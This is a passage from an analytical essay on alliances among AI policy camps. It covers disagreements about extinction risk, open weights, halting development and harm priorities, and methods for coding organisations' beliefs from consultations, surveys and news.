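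There were 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about human extinction. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and found real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of these, they used the models to look for the root divergence, the earliest conflict that did not depend on another conflict. In one pair, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, held that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while Yampolskiy held that nobody can control a superintelligence. The models traced the rest of their dispute to that disagreement.

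The paper gives the following shares. The last column shows the shares expected if each kind of premise were a root in proportion to how often it appears.

| Kind of premise | Share of root divergences (%) | Expected share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| Forecast | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Present or past fact | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 3.7 |
| Moral evaluation | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The sample on jobs was much smaller, with 39 disagreeing pairs, and the disagreements had causal roots in 59 per cent of cases and moral roots in none. Most of the dispute was about whether the history of earlier technologies is a reliable guide.

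These results favour the view that optimists and pessimists differ in their expectations, though the figures contain unexplained discrepancies. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100, and the paper later classifies 518 causal roots on extinction, although 36.9 per cent of 1,072 is only about 395.

The design of the study also makes values hard to detect. Speakers left more than 90 per cent of the moral premises unstated, so the models supplied them, often with premises nobody disputes, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. Nobody had to say how much present injustice they would tolerate to reduce the risk of extinction. An earlier study by Koçak, Puranam and a colleague found that language models tend to attribute conflicts to causal beliefs too often. The 1,072 pairs also come from only 69 conclusions, so a few talkative guests could strongly affect the percentages.

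More importantly for research on coalitions, the study compares optimists with pessimists, so it provides little evidence about the ethics camp. About 88 per cent of Fridman's guests were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60 per cent of those who discussed AI risk. People who consider extinction a distraction from discrimination might not appear at all in a sample of arguments about extinction.

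Boine explains the distance between ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates differently. She thinks they disagree about what kind of thing AI is, and therefore about which precedents are relevant and which harms to look for, but that their views aren't necessarily incompatible. The large share of definitional roots on the podcast is consistent with her explanation, though the disputants there are different.

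A thought experiment suggests that values matter here as well. Suppose an ethics advocate became convinced that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. She would move closer to the other camp, because she would have every reason to try to prevent the deaths of the people she defends. Now suppose a catastrophic-risk advocate became convinced that advanced AI was mostly hype. He would not necessarily move closer to her camp. If he cared above all about the number of lives at stake, he might turn to pandemics or nuclear war instead of biased hiring software.

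The rival explanations probably apply to different pairs of camps. Catastrophic-risk advocates and accelerationists seem to disagree mainly about what AI will do and whether people can control it. Catastrophic-risk and ethics advocates disagree about that too, but many of them would probably still rank problems differently if they agreed on every forecast. There is much less evidence about the ethics camp, and a survey that asked all three camps to choose between present and future harms under the same assumed forecast would test whether their priorities still differ.

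### Why the answer matters for alliances

Research can settle some disagreements about facts and causes, while people who disagree about values usually have to bargain. Truong and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by two of them, and they report vignette studies in which people saw moral differences as harder to resolve and more likely to damage relationships. For an alliance, this means that new evidence may bring partners closer if they differ only in their forecasts, but those who differ in values may still want different things after seeing it.

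But factual disputes differ in how far evidence can settle them. We will know in 2028 whether a system can complete a given task by then. Other disputes are harder to settle. Truong and colleagues grouped the causal disagreements about extinction and found a recurring clash between those who see AI as designed by people and those who see it as emerging in ways that may surprise them. They judge that experiments or simulations could directly address some of these disagreements, such as what regulation would do. They think research can only narrow the possibilities on others, such as whether safeguards can keep up, and that evidence can do little to settle whether the danger comes from human misuse or from advanced AI itself.

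This last kind of dispute is awkward for the framework because it involves a deep-core belief that is not a value. Someone who believes that designers generally keep control of complex systems would apply that belief to financial markets or genetics as well, so it fits the definition of deep-core. It may also be as slow to change as a value. An analyst who codes only values as deep-core will therefore overestimate how easily evidence could reconcile accelerationists with catastrophic-risk advocates. The fifth question is included to avoid this error.

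Explaining to opponents how differently they think does not always help. Truong and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who learned how differently an opponent thought became less open to that person's arguments. They suspect that the information turned a disagreement into a matter of group identity. Experiments in which opposed forecasters debate each other test more directly how far evidence can reduce disagreement.

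### The charge of a suspect ideology

Some AI ethics advocates object to beliefs of the catastrophic-risk camp that are more basic than its forecasts. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case for this objection in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements variously aim to enhance human beings through technology, spread intelligence through space, or do the most good over the very long term. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to the magazine's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

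Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that the movements holding these values use the threat of human extinction to justify costly or harmful projects. Torres considers the futures that accelerationists and effective altruists want to be nearly identical. If so, the two groups share the same deep-core values even though they disagree about how fast to develop AI, and an ethics advocate has little reason to prefer either.

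One reply is that an argument's origins don't determine whether it is sound. If developers can't control a superintelligence, that remains true whoever first worried about it. Evidence from the podcast gives this reply some support. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions relied on moral premises slightly less than neutral ones did, by about three percentage points, and critics can examine the causal claims without asking about the speaker's philosophy. But the study recorded only what guests said, and they may have left out the values that drew them to the subject.

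Another reply is that the acronym treats a varied group as uniform. A person can fear extinction without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space, and many who want AGI have never heard of cosmism. Even Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes, and that many people who work on AI don't realize how close they are to them. Globaia describes the paper's claim as being about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI. On that reading, the charge applies more directly to developers than to people who campaign to stop them.

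In her essay, Boine answers the related accusation that talk of AGI is insincere. She points out that OpenAI's founders created it to build AGI, and that most of the first people to join did so because they believed in the mission. This is evidence against Bender and Hanna's view, but it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, who can accept that the believers are sincere and still object to what they believe. A coder can't use both accusations to explain the same statement, because one assumes that the speaker holds the ideology and the other that the speaker is pretending to.

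Given these replies, the charge does not hold for the camp as a whole. But some influential catastrophic-risk advocates do give enormous weight to people who may live in the distant future, and partners who put present injustice first have reason to ask what those advocates would sacrifice for that future. The answer is recorded separately for each organisation under the first of the five questions.

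### Two coding errors

Coders can go wrong when they infer a camp's beliefs from its label, because labels often come from opponents, who tend to merge groups that see themselves as rivals. Axios quotes Andreessen listing "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a single campaign against technology, so a coder who relied on him would put catastrophic-risk and ethics advocates in one camp. Torres groups accelerationists with effective altruists, which would lead a coder to put catastrophic-risk advocates in the same camp as Andreessen.

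Even neutral labels mislead coders. Truong and colleagues use "boomer" and "doomer" for people who reach optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. LeCun counts as a boomer because he considers sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence implausible. But he also expects society to keep improving AI's guardrails, as engineers did over decades with jet engines, which is compatible with a good deal of regulation. Nothing in his argument shows that he thinks technology is good by default. Speakers rarely state their moral premises, so coders will be inclined to infer them from the label. The remedy is to remove names and affiliations from the passages before coding and to leave unstated premises uncoded.

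The other error is to infer beliefs from funding. In June 2023, Fudzilla (2023) reported Andreessen's claim that Big Tech companies promote doomsday views because regulation would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. The same article noted that Andreessen had himself invested in AI. If money reveals belief, his views are as suspect as theirs, and neither side has sincere views for a coder to record. A milder form of this objection applies to Gebru and Torres, whose method drew partly on financial ties between organisations, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. Such ties can show who depends on whom, but a grant recipient may not share the donor's philosophy.

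The podcast data allow a rough check on how well occupation predicts opinion. Technology executives were somewhat less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, but the difference was only marginally significant, and no profession was significantly more or less likely than academics to reach optimistic ones. Occupation is a crude proxy for financial interest, and executives may choose their words carefully in public. Still, classifying everyone on an AI company's payroll as an optimist would have produced many errors.

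Someone who hasn't seen the belief codes should record funding in a separate column. The analyst can then test whether funding and beliefs are correlated. If the coder used funding to infer beliefs, the two will appear correlated even if funding is unrelated to what people actually believe.

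## Separating policy-core disputes from secondary ones

Organisations announce which AI bills they support, so their policy positions are much easier to find than their deep-core beliefs. Sorting those positions into policy-core and secondary ones is harder. An analyst will expect an alliance to survive a quarrel about the open release of AI models if they treat the issue as secondary, but to break if they place it in the policy core.

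### Three tests

An analyst can put three questions to each item, one group at a time:

1. Does the item apply across the whole subsystem, or only to one part of it?
2. Does it settle who decides, or whose welfare comes first?
3. Would the group reject an otherwise good bill over it?

The question about scope follows from the definitions of the two layers. Sabatier and Weible illustrate the difference with air pollution, saying that people change their minds more readily about its causes in one city, such as Los Angeles, than about its causes nationwide. Scope does not depend on how many companies a rule binds. A reporting deadline may bind every developer and still concern only one procedure.

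The question about authority and welfare covers two of the most important components of the policy core. The question about rejection measures how much the item matters to the group. Sabatier and Weible expect a policy-core preference to be highly salient and long disputed, but most disputes over frontier AI are recent, so asking what a group would give up is more practical.

An item belongs to a group's policy core if the answer to all three questions is yes. If an item settles who decides but the group would accept the bill either way, the group has no strong belief at stake in the dispute. A group's willingness to reject the bill over an item isn't enough by itself either, because a company may oppose a good bill over a fee.

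Evidence of rejection, like any evidence used to assign beliefs to layers, must predate the dispute the analyst wants to explain. It could be the group's opposition to an earlier bill that it mostly liked, or a survey that describes the same bill twice with one clause changed.

Sabatier and Weible find that two or three policy-core beliefs are usually enough to identify the main coalitions, but they recommend measuring as many as possible because the remaining beliefs often explain splits inside a coalition. A study that measured only whether people think AI needs regulation would group catastrophic-risk advocates with ethics advocates and miss their disagreements.

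### Why scholars draw the line in different places

Researchers have classified very similar beliefs in opposite ways. Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022) collect examples in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration*. Leach and Sabatier treated views on the seriousness of 13 problems as policy-core, while Henry and colleagues treated views on the severity of problems in a planning region as secondary. Ingold classed a carbon tax and tradable permits as secondary. Leifeld, studying German pensions, found that agreement on instruments drew political actors together. Kukkonen and colleagues concluded that nobody can classify instruments in advance, because their role depends on the subsystem.

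Policy-core and secondary beliefs are hard to separate partly because their definitions combine how broad a belief is, how much it expresses values and how hard it is to change, and these properties don't always occur together. A carbon tax, for example, is a policy instrument, but it also expresses a view about who should pay for pollution.

A researcher's sources can also affect which beliefs are classed as policy-core. In their Swiss surveys, Ingold and colleagues took many of their policy-core items from studies of neighbouring fields and their secondary items largely from laws and official plans. A proposal that appears in a government plan may therefore be classed as secondary even if people have fought over it for years. Ingold and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hard to set.

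Karimo and colleagues propose identifying which beliefs matter from the actors' own disagreements. They used surveys conducted between 2010 and 2016 of about 750 organisations involved in climate policy in 11 countries. For each country, they picked the ten statements on which answers varied most. The reality of climate change was among the least divisive issues in every country. Nuclear power, which many researchers would call an instrument, was among the ten most divisive in nine countries. The exceptions were Germany, which had just decided to abandon nuclear power, and Portugal, which has no reactors.

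Agreement on the divisive statements predicted long-term collaboration in ten of the 11 countries, agreement on general policy beliefs also in ten, and agreement on instruments in eight. The estimated effect was largest for divisive statements in five countries, for general beliefs in two and for instruments in two, with ties in the others. Divisive statements therefore had a modest advantage, and some of it follows from the method, because a belief that everyone holds can't distinguish organisations that collaborate from those that don't. The surveys also took place only once in each country, so some organisations may have come to agree because they worked together.

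In nine countries, the effect of agreeing on divisive matters did not depend on how far two organisations agreed on general policy beliefs. This result fits poorly with the prediction about partners who agree only on secondary matters. If the same is true of AI, groups with different basic aims could work together because they share a position on a contested policy instrument. The surveys do not show whether they would keep working together after a dispute over those aims.

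For AI, it would be useful to measure disagreement both across the whole subsystem and among supporters of regulation, because a belief that separates supporters from opponents helps hold an alliance together, while one that divides supporters can break it.

### Ten AI items

The table applies the three tests to frontier AI policy, with supporters of regulation in mind. A compute threshold is the amount of computing power used in training above which a rule applies to a model. The placements are starting points derived from the definitions, and a coder should check them against each group's record.

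| Item | Applies across the subsystem? | Settles who decides or whose welfare comes first? | Would groups reject a good bill over it? | Usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards or company self-regulation | Yes | Yes, public authority or the companies | Often | Policy core |
| A halt to frontier development | Yes | Yes, whether the public may forbid a technology | Often, on both sides | Policy core |
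| Open release of model weights | Yes | Yes, who controls capable models | Often, among groups that work on the issue | Policy core |
| Priority between present and catastrophic harms | Yes | Yes, whose welfare comes first | Sometimes, though many bills avoid the choice | Policy core |
| Liability for harm | Mostly | Partly, who bears the losses | Depends on the group | Borderline |
| Audits | No, one way of checking | Only if the company controls the auditor | Rarely | Secondary |
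| Incident reporting | No, one procedure | No | Rarely | Secondary |
| Whistleblower protection | No, people who report dangers at work | No | Rarely | Secondary |
| Compute thresholds | No, the reach of a particular rule | Only if they cap development | Rarely | Secondary |
| Penalties | No, one part of enforcement | Only if they are too low to bind anyone | Rarely | Secondary |

Liability is on the border between policy-core and secondary disputes because a group may see it either as one way to make developers careful or as a matter of justice for the people developers injure. AI companies have also taken opposite sides on it, possibly for commercial reasons.

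Several secondary items can reopen the choice between binding standards and self-regulation. If a company may choose its auditor, write the audit's terms and keep the findings private, a legal duty to undergo audits still leaves the company largely in charge. A fine that costs less than compliance has a similar effect. Coders should therefore read the full clause as well as its heading.

The choice between binding standards and self-regulation mostly separates supporters of regulation from its opponents. The remaining three policy-core items divide the supporters.

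### Open weights: safety control against concentrated power

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. A developer who releases them openly lets anyone download, run and alter the model.

The best argument for restricting the open release of model weights is that nobody can undo a release. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. After an open release, it has no such control over the copies, and users can remove the safeguards through further training. If such a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, public safety would depend on the least responsible person with the hardware to run it. Testing before release reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because people may later find uses that the testers missed.

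The best argument for open release is that keeping the weights private would give a few companies the power to decide who may use the most capable models, at what price and for which purposes. Outside researchers could examine those models only as far as the owners allowed, and universities, small firms and poorer countries would depend on the owners' goodwill. People who fear catastrophe can also make this argument, since a company or government with sole control of very capable AI might be impossible to remove from power.

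Some of the dispute over open models is about facts, such as how much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do and whether defenders gain as much from it as attackers. Tests could answer these questions for one model at a time, but they can't determine whom to trust with a model that is too dangerous to release.

An analyst can help locate the disagreement by asking the advocate of openness whether to release a model that has failed a weapons test, and the advocate of restriction whether to release one that has passed every test. If the advocate of openness would withhold the failed model and the advocate of restriction would release the safe one, they share a policy-core belief and disagree about a threshold. If the advocate of openness would release the failed model anyway, because they believe no company should hold such power alone, the dispute is in the policy core.

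People from different camps can also agree on this issue. An ethics advocate who favours open release because she distrusts large companies may agree with Andreessen, who has accused those companies of using fear to suppress open-source competitors. Their agreement would be fragile, like any other that covers one measure but not its purpose.

### Halting development or governing its use

Some catastrophic-risk advocates want to stop the development of more capable models, at least until researchers can show that people could control them. Other supporters of regulation would let development continue and regulate how companies and public agencies use the models.

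The case for a halt depends on when the danger begins. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, rules on how AI is used would come too late, because a system could escape control before any customer had used it. Lawmakers usually improve rules after something goes wrong, but they couldn't do so after human extinction. Each company also has a reason to continue while its rivals do, so a voluntary halt is unlikely to last.

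The case for governing use starts with the fact that harm depends heavily on what people do with a system. The same model can help a student with an essay or a benefits office refuse a valid claim, and halting new models would not help the claimant. A halt would also delay medical and scientific benefits. A country that stopped alone might leave the lead to a less careful one, while a worldwide halt would require inspectors with far-reaching powers over computing. Someone who distrusts concentrated power could object to those inspectors as strongly as to the AI companies.

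Advocates of a halt can answer that the difficulty of stopping doesn't make it safe to continue. Yampolskiy accepts both points, calling a pause necessary but not feasible. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether warning signs would appear in time to act on them, and on who should carry the burden of proof until then. A halt requires developers to show first that a system is safe, while a law that governs only use lets them build what they like and leaves the authorities to find the harm.

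A conditional halt, which would take effect only if a model failed a specified test, might attract people on both sides. The partners would then argue about the test, and that argument could be a policy-core dispute even though it looks secondary. If one partner wants a test that no model could pass and the other wants one that every model would pass, they still disagree about whether development should continue.

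An analyst can find out where a group stands by asking whether it would still want to halt AI development if the law governed every present use of AI well. A labour union might say no, because it wanted a halt only to protect jobs, while a group that fears loss of control would probably say yes.

### Which harms come first

A bill can address both discrimination and catastrophe, so coalition partners may never discuss which matters more. They have to when money, staff or legislative time is short, for instance when a new agency must choose between testing models for bias and testing them for knowledge of weapons. Disputes over budgets within a programme are normally secondary, but dividing an agency's budget between these two tasks means deciding whose welfare comes first, which is a policy-core question.

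People who put present harms first can point to known victims and available remedies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords similarly said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords' examples were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are not the main concerns of most AI ethics advocates.

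The same article on the UN compact argues that a focus on immediate harms also misses what AI may do to people in the Global South. It says wealthy parties who stress existential risk care about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Two groups can therefore agree to put present harms first and still disagree about whose harms they mean.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that catastrophic risk deserves attention because the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This risk management principle is a good reply to those who want to drop the subject because it is speculative. But it doesn't show that catastrophic risk should come first, because a risk can deserve attention without deserving most of the budget.

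*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) tries to connect the two priorities by arguing that the social and political effects of present AI could make other existential risks worse, as well as doing harm now. If so, partners could support some of the same measures for both reasons. But someone who opposes biased software only because it might weaken society's defences against catastrophe would lose interest in cases where it posed no such risk, while an ethics advocate would still care about the person who was refused a job.

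The dispute also involves the empirical claim that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this argument and questions each step. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry, and adds that more investment would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. It does accept that technology executives could cause a distraction if they resist regulation while recommending self-regulation.

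In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and another 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

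The three main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about all three topics. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

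Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. In the final study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The results are less consistent for the perceived impact of immediate harms. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered it by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found a small, non-significant increase. In the first experiment, the same kind of headlines slightly increased the belief that AI can cause immediate harms. On balance, the evidence is against the idea that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, at least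 when they have just read a few.

These ratings also don't show which harm people would prioritize if they had to choose. Legislators have to divide limited committee time between the two kinds of harm, but participants can rate both nine out of ten. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings, which come closer to a forced choice, but their main test of distraction uses the separate ratings.

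The experiments are even weaker evidence about advocates, who already have firm views and compete for grants, staff and access. They also do not cover legislators, who hear from lobbyists for months and must decide which bills to take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as unknown. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers would have to track hearings, grants and agency staffing over several years to test that claim.

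In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer worried about extinction, goes too far in saying the experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

A group's public statements are also weak evidence of its priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A catastrophic-risk group that acted on this argument would campaign on unemployment without changing its view of what matters most. A coder should therefore look at what the group funds and which clauses it refuses to trade away.

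### When one measure belongs to two layers

Suppose a catastrophic-risk group and an organisation of open-source developers both support a bill on incident reporting. A later draft requires developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model. The catastrophic-risk group considers this requirement secondary because it is one useful safeguard among several. The open-source developers see it as a ban on open release, since nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded. For them it is a policy-core dispute about who may control AI, and they would reject the bill over it.

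This difference can help the alliance. The catastrophic-risk group can exempt open models from the clause without giving up much, while the developers can't accept the clause without abandoning their purpose. But the group has to understand what the clause means to the developers. If it mistakes their objection for bargaining over details, it may offer a longer deadline or a smaller fine, and the developers will conclude that it doesn't understand or respect their position.

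If the catastrophic-risk group instead believes that open release of highly capable models must stop, both partners have a policy-core belief at stake, and no exemption can satisfy both. They can still cooperate on the reporting rule as long as nobody links it to the shutdown clause.

A compute threshold can also be a secondary issue in one law and a policy-core issue in another. A reporting law uses it to determine who must file a form, while a ban on training above the threshold limits what anyone may build. Two groups that easily agreed on the figure for the reporting law might fight bitterly over it for the ban.

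Partners also have an incentive to exaggerate how much a clause matters to them, because calling it fundamental may win them a concession. A group's past behaviour is a better guide than its declarations, especially if it once gave up a bill it wanted rather than accept a similar clause. Opponents can use the same record to identify a clause that one partner can't accept and the other can't give up, then propose it as an amendment to force the allies to vote on it.

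## Measuring beliefs from consultations, surveys and public statements

After assigning each item to a layer, an analyst needs to find out where every organisation stands on it. Few organisations answer the same list of questions, so most evidence comes from what they have written or said for other purposes. To identify coalitions from that material, the analyst makes many small decisions about texts, codes and arithmetic, some of which can determine whether a coalition appears in the results.

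### From texts to coalitions

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose texts in which the organisations had a similar chance to speak, and note the date and audience of each.
2. Write a list of claims that someone could support or reject, such as "developers should report serious incidents to a public agency", and assign each claim to a layer.
3. Record who makes each claim and whether they support or reject it.
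4. Ask a second person to code a sample of the same texts without seeing the first person's codes, and compare the results.
5. Calculate how similar each pair of organisations is, separately for policy-core and secondary claims.
6. Use a clustering procedure to look for groups with similar positions.
7. Look elsewhere for evidence that the members of a group draft, lobby or plan together.

The comparison between coders needs some care, because a simple percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people code 100 passages as supporting or rejecting a claim, and agree on 80 of them. If each of them codes 80 passages as support, they would agree on about 68 by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

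kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it gives (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, well below the 0.7 or 0.8 that researchers usually want. The coders should then rewrite the vague codes and test them on new passages.

### What each source records

| Source | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation replies | Detailed positions from many organisations at one time | Organisations choose whether to reply, and the government sets the subject |
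| Elite surveys, sent to organisations active in the field | The same questions for everyone, including who works with whom | Expensive to repeat, and many organisations do not answer |
| Testimony | Positions on a specific bill, sometimes under hostile questioning | Committees choose the witnesses |
| Joint letters | A text that every signatory accepts | Drafters leave out what the signatories disagree about |
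| News reports | Change over many years | Journalists choose whom to quote, and on what |

Joint letters are the most misleading source for finding partners that share only secondary beliefs. Two groups that agree on whistleblower protection and disagree on everything else will sign a letter about that subject, and the letter won't show their disagreements. Surveys are the best source because they can include questions about the subjects that partners avoid. But Leifeld (2020), in *Policy Debates and Discourse Network Analysis*, notes that surveys usually cost too much to repeat, so they seldom show how positions change.

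The choice of source also determines which actors appear in the data. In the German debate on AI described below, ministries appeared in the newspapers but not in the parliamentary debates or the government's consultation. An analyst who read only consultation replies would have missed the ministries, which drafted the policy. It is safest to combine at least two sources and check whether each organisation takes the same position across them.

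### Calculating agreement in a debate

In discourse network analysis, researchers code which actors support or reject which claims in public texts, then build networks from the results. Leifeld (2017), in *Discourse Network Analysis*, codes each statement by actor, claim, support or rejection, and date. He recommends counting an actor's position on a claim only once per period, because the number of repetitions may depend on how often journalists asked about it.

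Two simple counts then describe any pair of actors:

congruence = claims that both support + claims that both reject

conflict = claims that one supports and the other rejects

Raw congruence makes talkative actors look central. In the German debate on pensions in the first half of 2000, government bodies and parties had links to almost everyone, partly because journalists quote whoever is in charge and partly because a party's wings often disagree in public. Leifeld therefore divides congruence by the average number of different claims that the two actors address:

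normalised congruence = congruence / average number of claims

If one actor makes 6 claims, another makes 4, and they agree on 3, the value is 3 divided by the average of 5, or 0.6. If the first actor had made 16 claims, the same three agreements would give only 3/10, or 0.3. In the pension debate, this division revealed separate coalitions where the raw counts had shown one crowded centre. Leifeld grants that the crowded centre may also be a real feature of a debate, so a careful study would show the results both with and without the division.

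Other measures give different values for the same pair. Cosine similarity divides the three agreements by the square root of 6 × 4, which gives 0.61. Jaccard similarity divides them by the seven distinct positions the two actors take between them, which gives 0.43. (Leifeld's chapter prints one minus this ratio, which measures distance.) A reader therefore can't compare scores from two studies without checking which formula each one used.

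None of these three measures counts conflict. The value of 0.6 stays the same whether the second actor's remaining claim concerns a separate subject or contradicts the first actor. Leifeld addresses this by subtracting conflict from congruence, so a contradiction reduces the score from 3 to 2. This works better for studying fragile alliances, where a single contradiction may matter more than several agreements.

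Public statements are dated, so researchers can use them to follow coalitions over time. Leifeld coded 7,249 newspaper statements by 246 organisations on 68 proposals for German pensions between 1993 and 2001. One dominant coalition gave way to two opposing ones, and some of its members changed sides before the government introduced private pension savings in 2001. A single survey could not have shown these changes. Dates also help researchers avoid false matches, because the same claim may mean something different years later. For example, a call for "testing before release" meant more when few AI developers tested their models.

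Coders using this method have to find each statement, identify the actor, choose the claim and judge the stance. If two coders agree on each decision 90 per cent of the time, and their agreement on one decision doesn't depend on the others, they will agree on all four only about 66 per cent of the time. In 2020, Leifeld still listed measures of coder agreement suited to this method as work to be done.

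### German AI debates coded by topic

In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) applied the method to German debates on AI from November 2017 to November 2019, a year on either side of the national AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements by hand. Of these, 3,762 came from comments in the government's consultation, 2,081 from speeches in parliament and 578 from a random selection of 281 newspaper articles.

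For each statement, the researchers recorded the speaker, their organisation and the policy area they connected with AI. Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. Beyond that, they tended to link it to their usual subjects. The Greens connected AI with the environment and transport, and the Social Democrats with labour and education. The health ministry spoke only about health. In the consultation, companies, business associations and scientists all linked AI to technology and domestic commerce, while citizen groups mostly focused on other areas.

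Lemke and colleagues recorded which topics speakers raised, but not whether they supported or rejected anything. In their data, the far-right Alternative für Deutschland and the far-left party Die Linke were both strongly linked to the topic of civil rights. A coalition map built from shared topics would connect these two parties, although the data don't show that they want the same civil rights policy. Leifeld warns against this error. Lemke and colleagues avoid it in their networks, which connect actors to topics instead of to each other. But they conclude that companies, business groups and scientists "voice rather similar positions" on AI, when the data show only that these groups raised similar topics.

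The study also illustrates how much results depend on the method and the source. In Lemke and colleagues' keyword counts, government operations and international cooperation were prominent in parliament and technology was less so, but when they coded speeches by hand, technology was central for every party. The topics of the consultation correlated closely with those of the national strategy (0.9), newspaper topics less so (0.77) and parliamentary topics much less (0.51). The high figure for the consultation is unsurprising, since participants were commenting on parts of the strategy.

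The study found that business and citizen groups mostly talked about different subjects. Leifeld distinguishes this from open conflict. The distinction matters for alliances because two groups that have only talked about different subjects may be compatible, or may disagree without knowing it yet.

### Keywords in the EU's 2020 consultation

Lake's master's thesis, submitted at Leiden University in January 2026, tries to identify the beliefs of a much wider range of organisations. In 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on its White Paper on AI, an early outline of the policy that became the AI Act. Lake started with 440 position papers from the consultation and kept 326, excluding papers that were too short or not in English. These criteria, which he describes as neutral about content, do not affect all organisations equally. The excluded papers include one in German from the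 Austrian trade union federation and one in French from the body that represents European bar associations.

Lake wrote rules that assign each sentence to a theme and a layer of belief based on the words it contains. "Fundamental rights" marks a sentence as deep-core, "certification" as policy-core and "facial recognition" as secondary. Explicit demands receive a higher weight than descriptions, and if a sentence matches several rules, only the one with the highest weight counts. He added up the weights for each organisation, adjusted the total for the length of its paper, and used k-means clustering to sort the organisations into six groups.

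The largest group emphasised technical governance, such as standards and risk assessment, and included companies, universities, public authorities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). NGOs supplied about 44 per cent of the papers in the rights-oriented group, but business organisations supplied 15 per cent. Companies and business associations made up about 70 per cent of the industry-oriented group. The other three groups emphasised innovation and competitiveness, medical and other sectoral safety, or a mixture of themes. Lake concludes that the disagreement did not simply divide industry from civil society.

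Lake then applied the same rules to the White Paper and to the final AI Act of 2024. Regulation, oversight and prohibitions took up a larger share of the Act than of the White Paper, while innovation, liability and general talk of risk took up less. The technical governance group's profile stayed closest to official policy, while the match weakened more for the rights-oriented group and most for the innovation and industry groups. He attributes this to "institutional filtering", meaning that EU law can incorporate a demand for a duty or a procedure more easily than a broad value or strategy.

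If he is right, lawmaking tends to remove the reasons that divide partners who share only secondary beliefs and to keep the instruments they agree on. Such a partnership could survive a law's adoption but fail later, when regulators have to decide what the law is for. The thesis offers only limited support for this, because its rules mostly detect which subjects are discussed.

Examples in Lake's appendix show that the rules can classify sentences by topic rather than by the belief they express. IDEMIA, a company that sells biometric technology, urges that citizens learn of "the benefits of facial recognition". The rules put this sentence under biometrics and surveillance, where they would also put a warning about facial recognition. Another sentence counts as a deep-core belief about markets merely because it mentions the Catalan Competition Authority and so contains the word "competition".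 Companies and NGOs could therefore be grouped together because they write about the same topics, which would make the groups look more mixed than the organisations' beliefs justify.

The comparison with the AI Act has a similar weakness. "Regulation" is one of the words that mark a sentence as about governance, and an EU regulation constantly refers to itself as "this Regulation". Unless the full rules exclude that phrase, some of the growth in governance sentences comes from legal drafting. Lake also says that the changes were already visible in the Commission's proposal, but he compared only the White Paper and the final Act.

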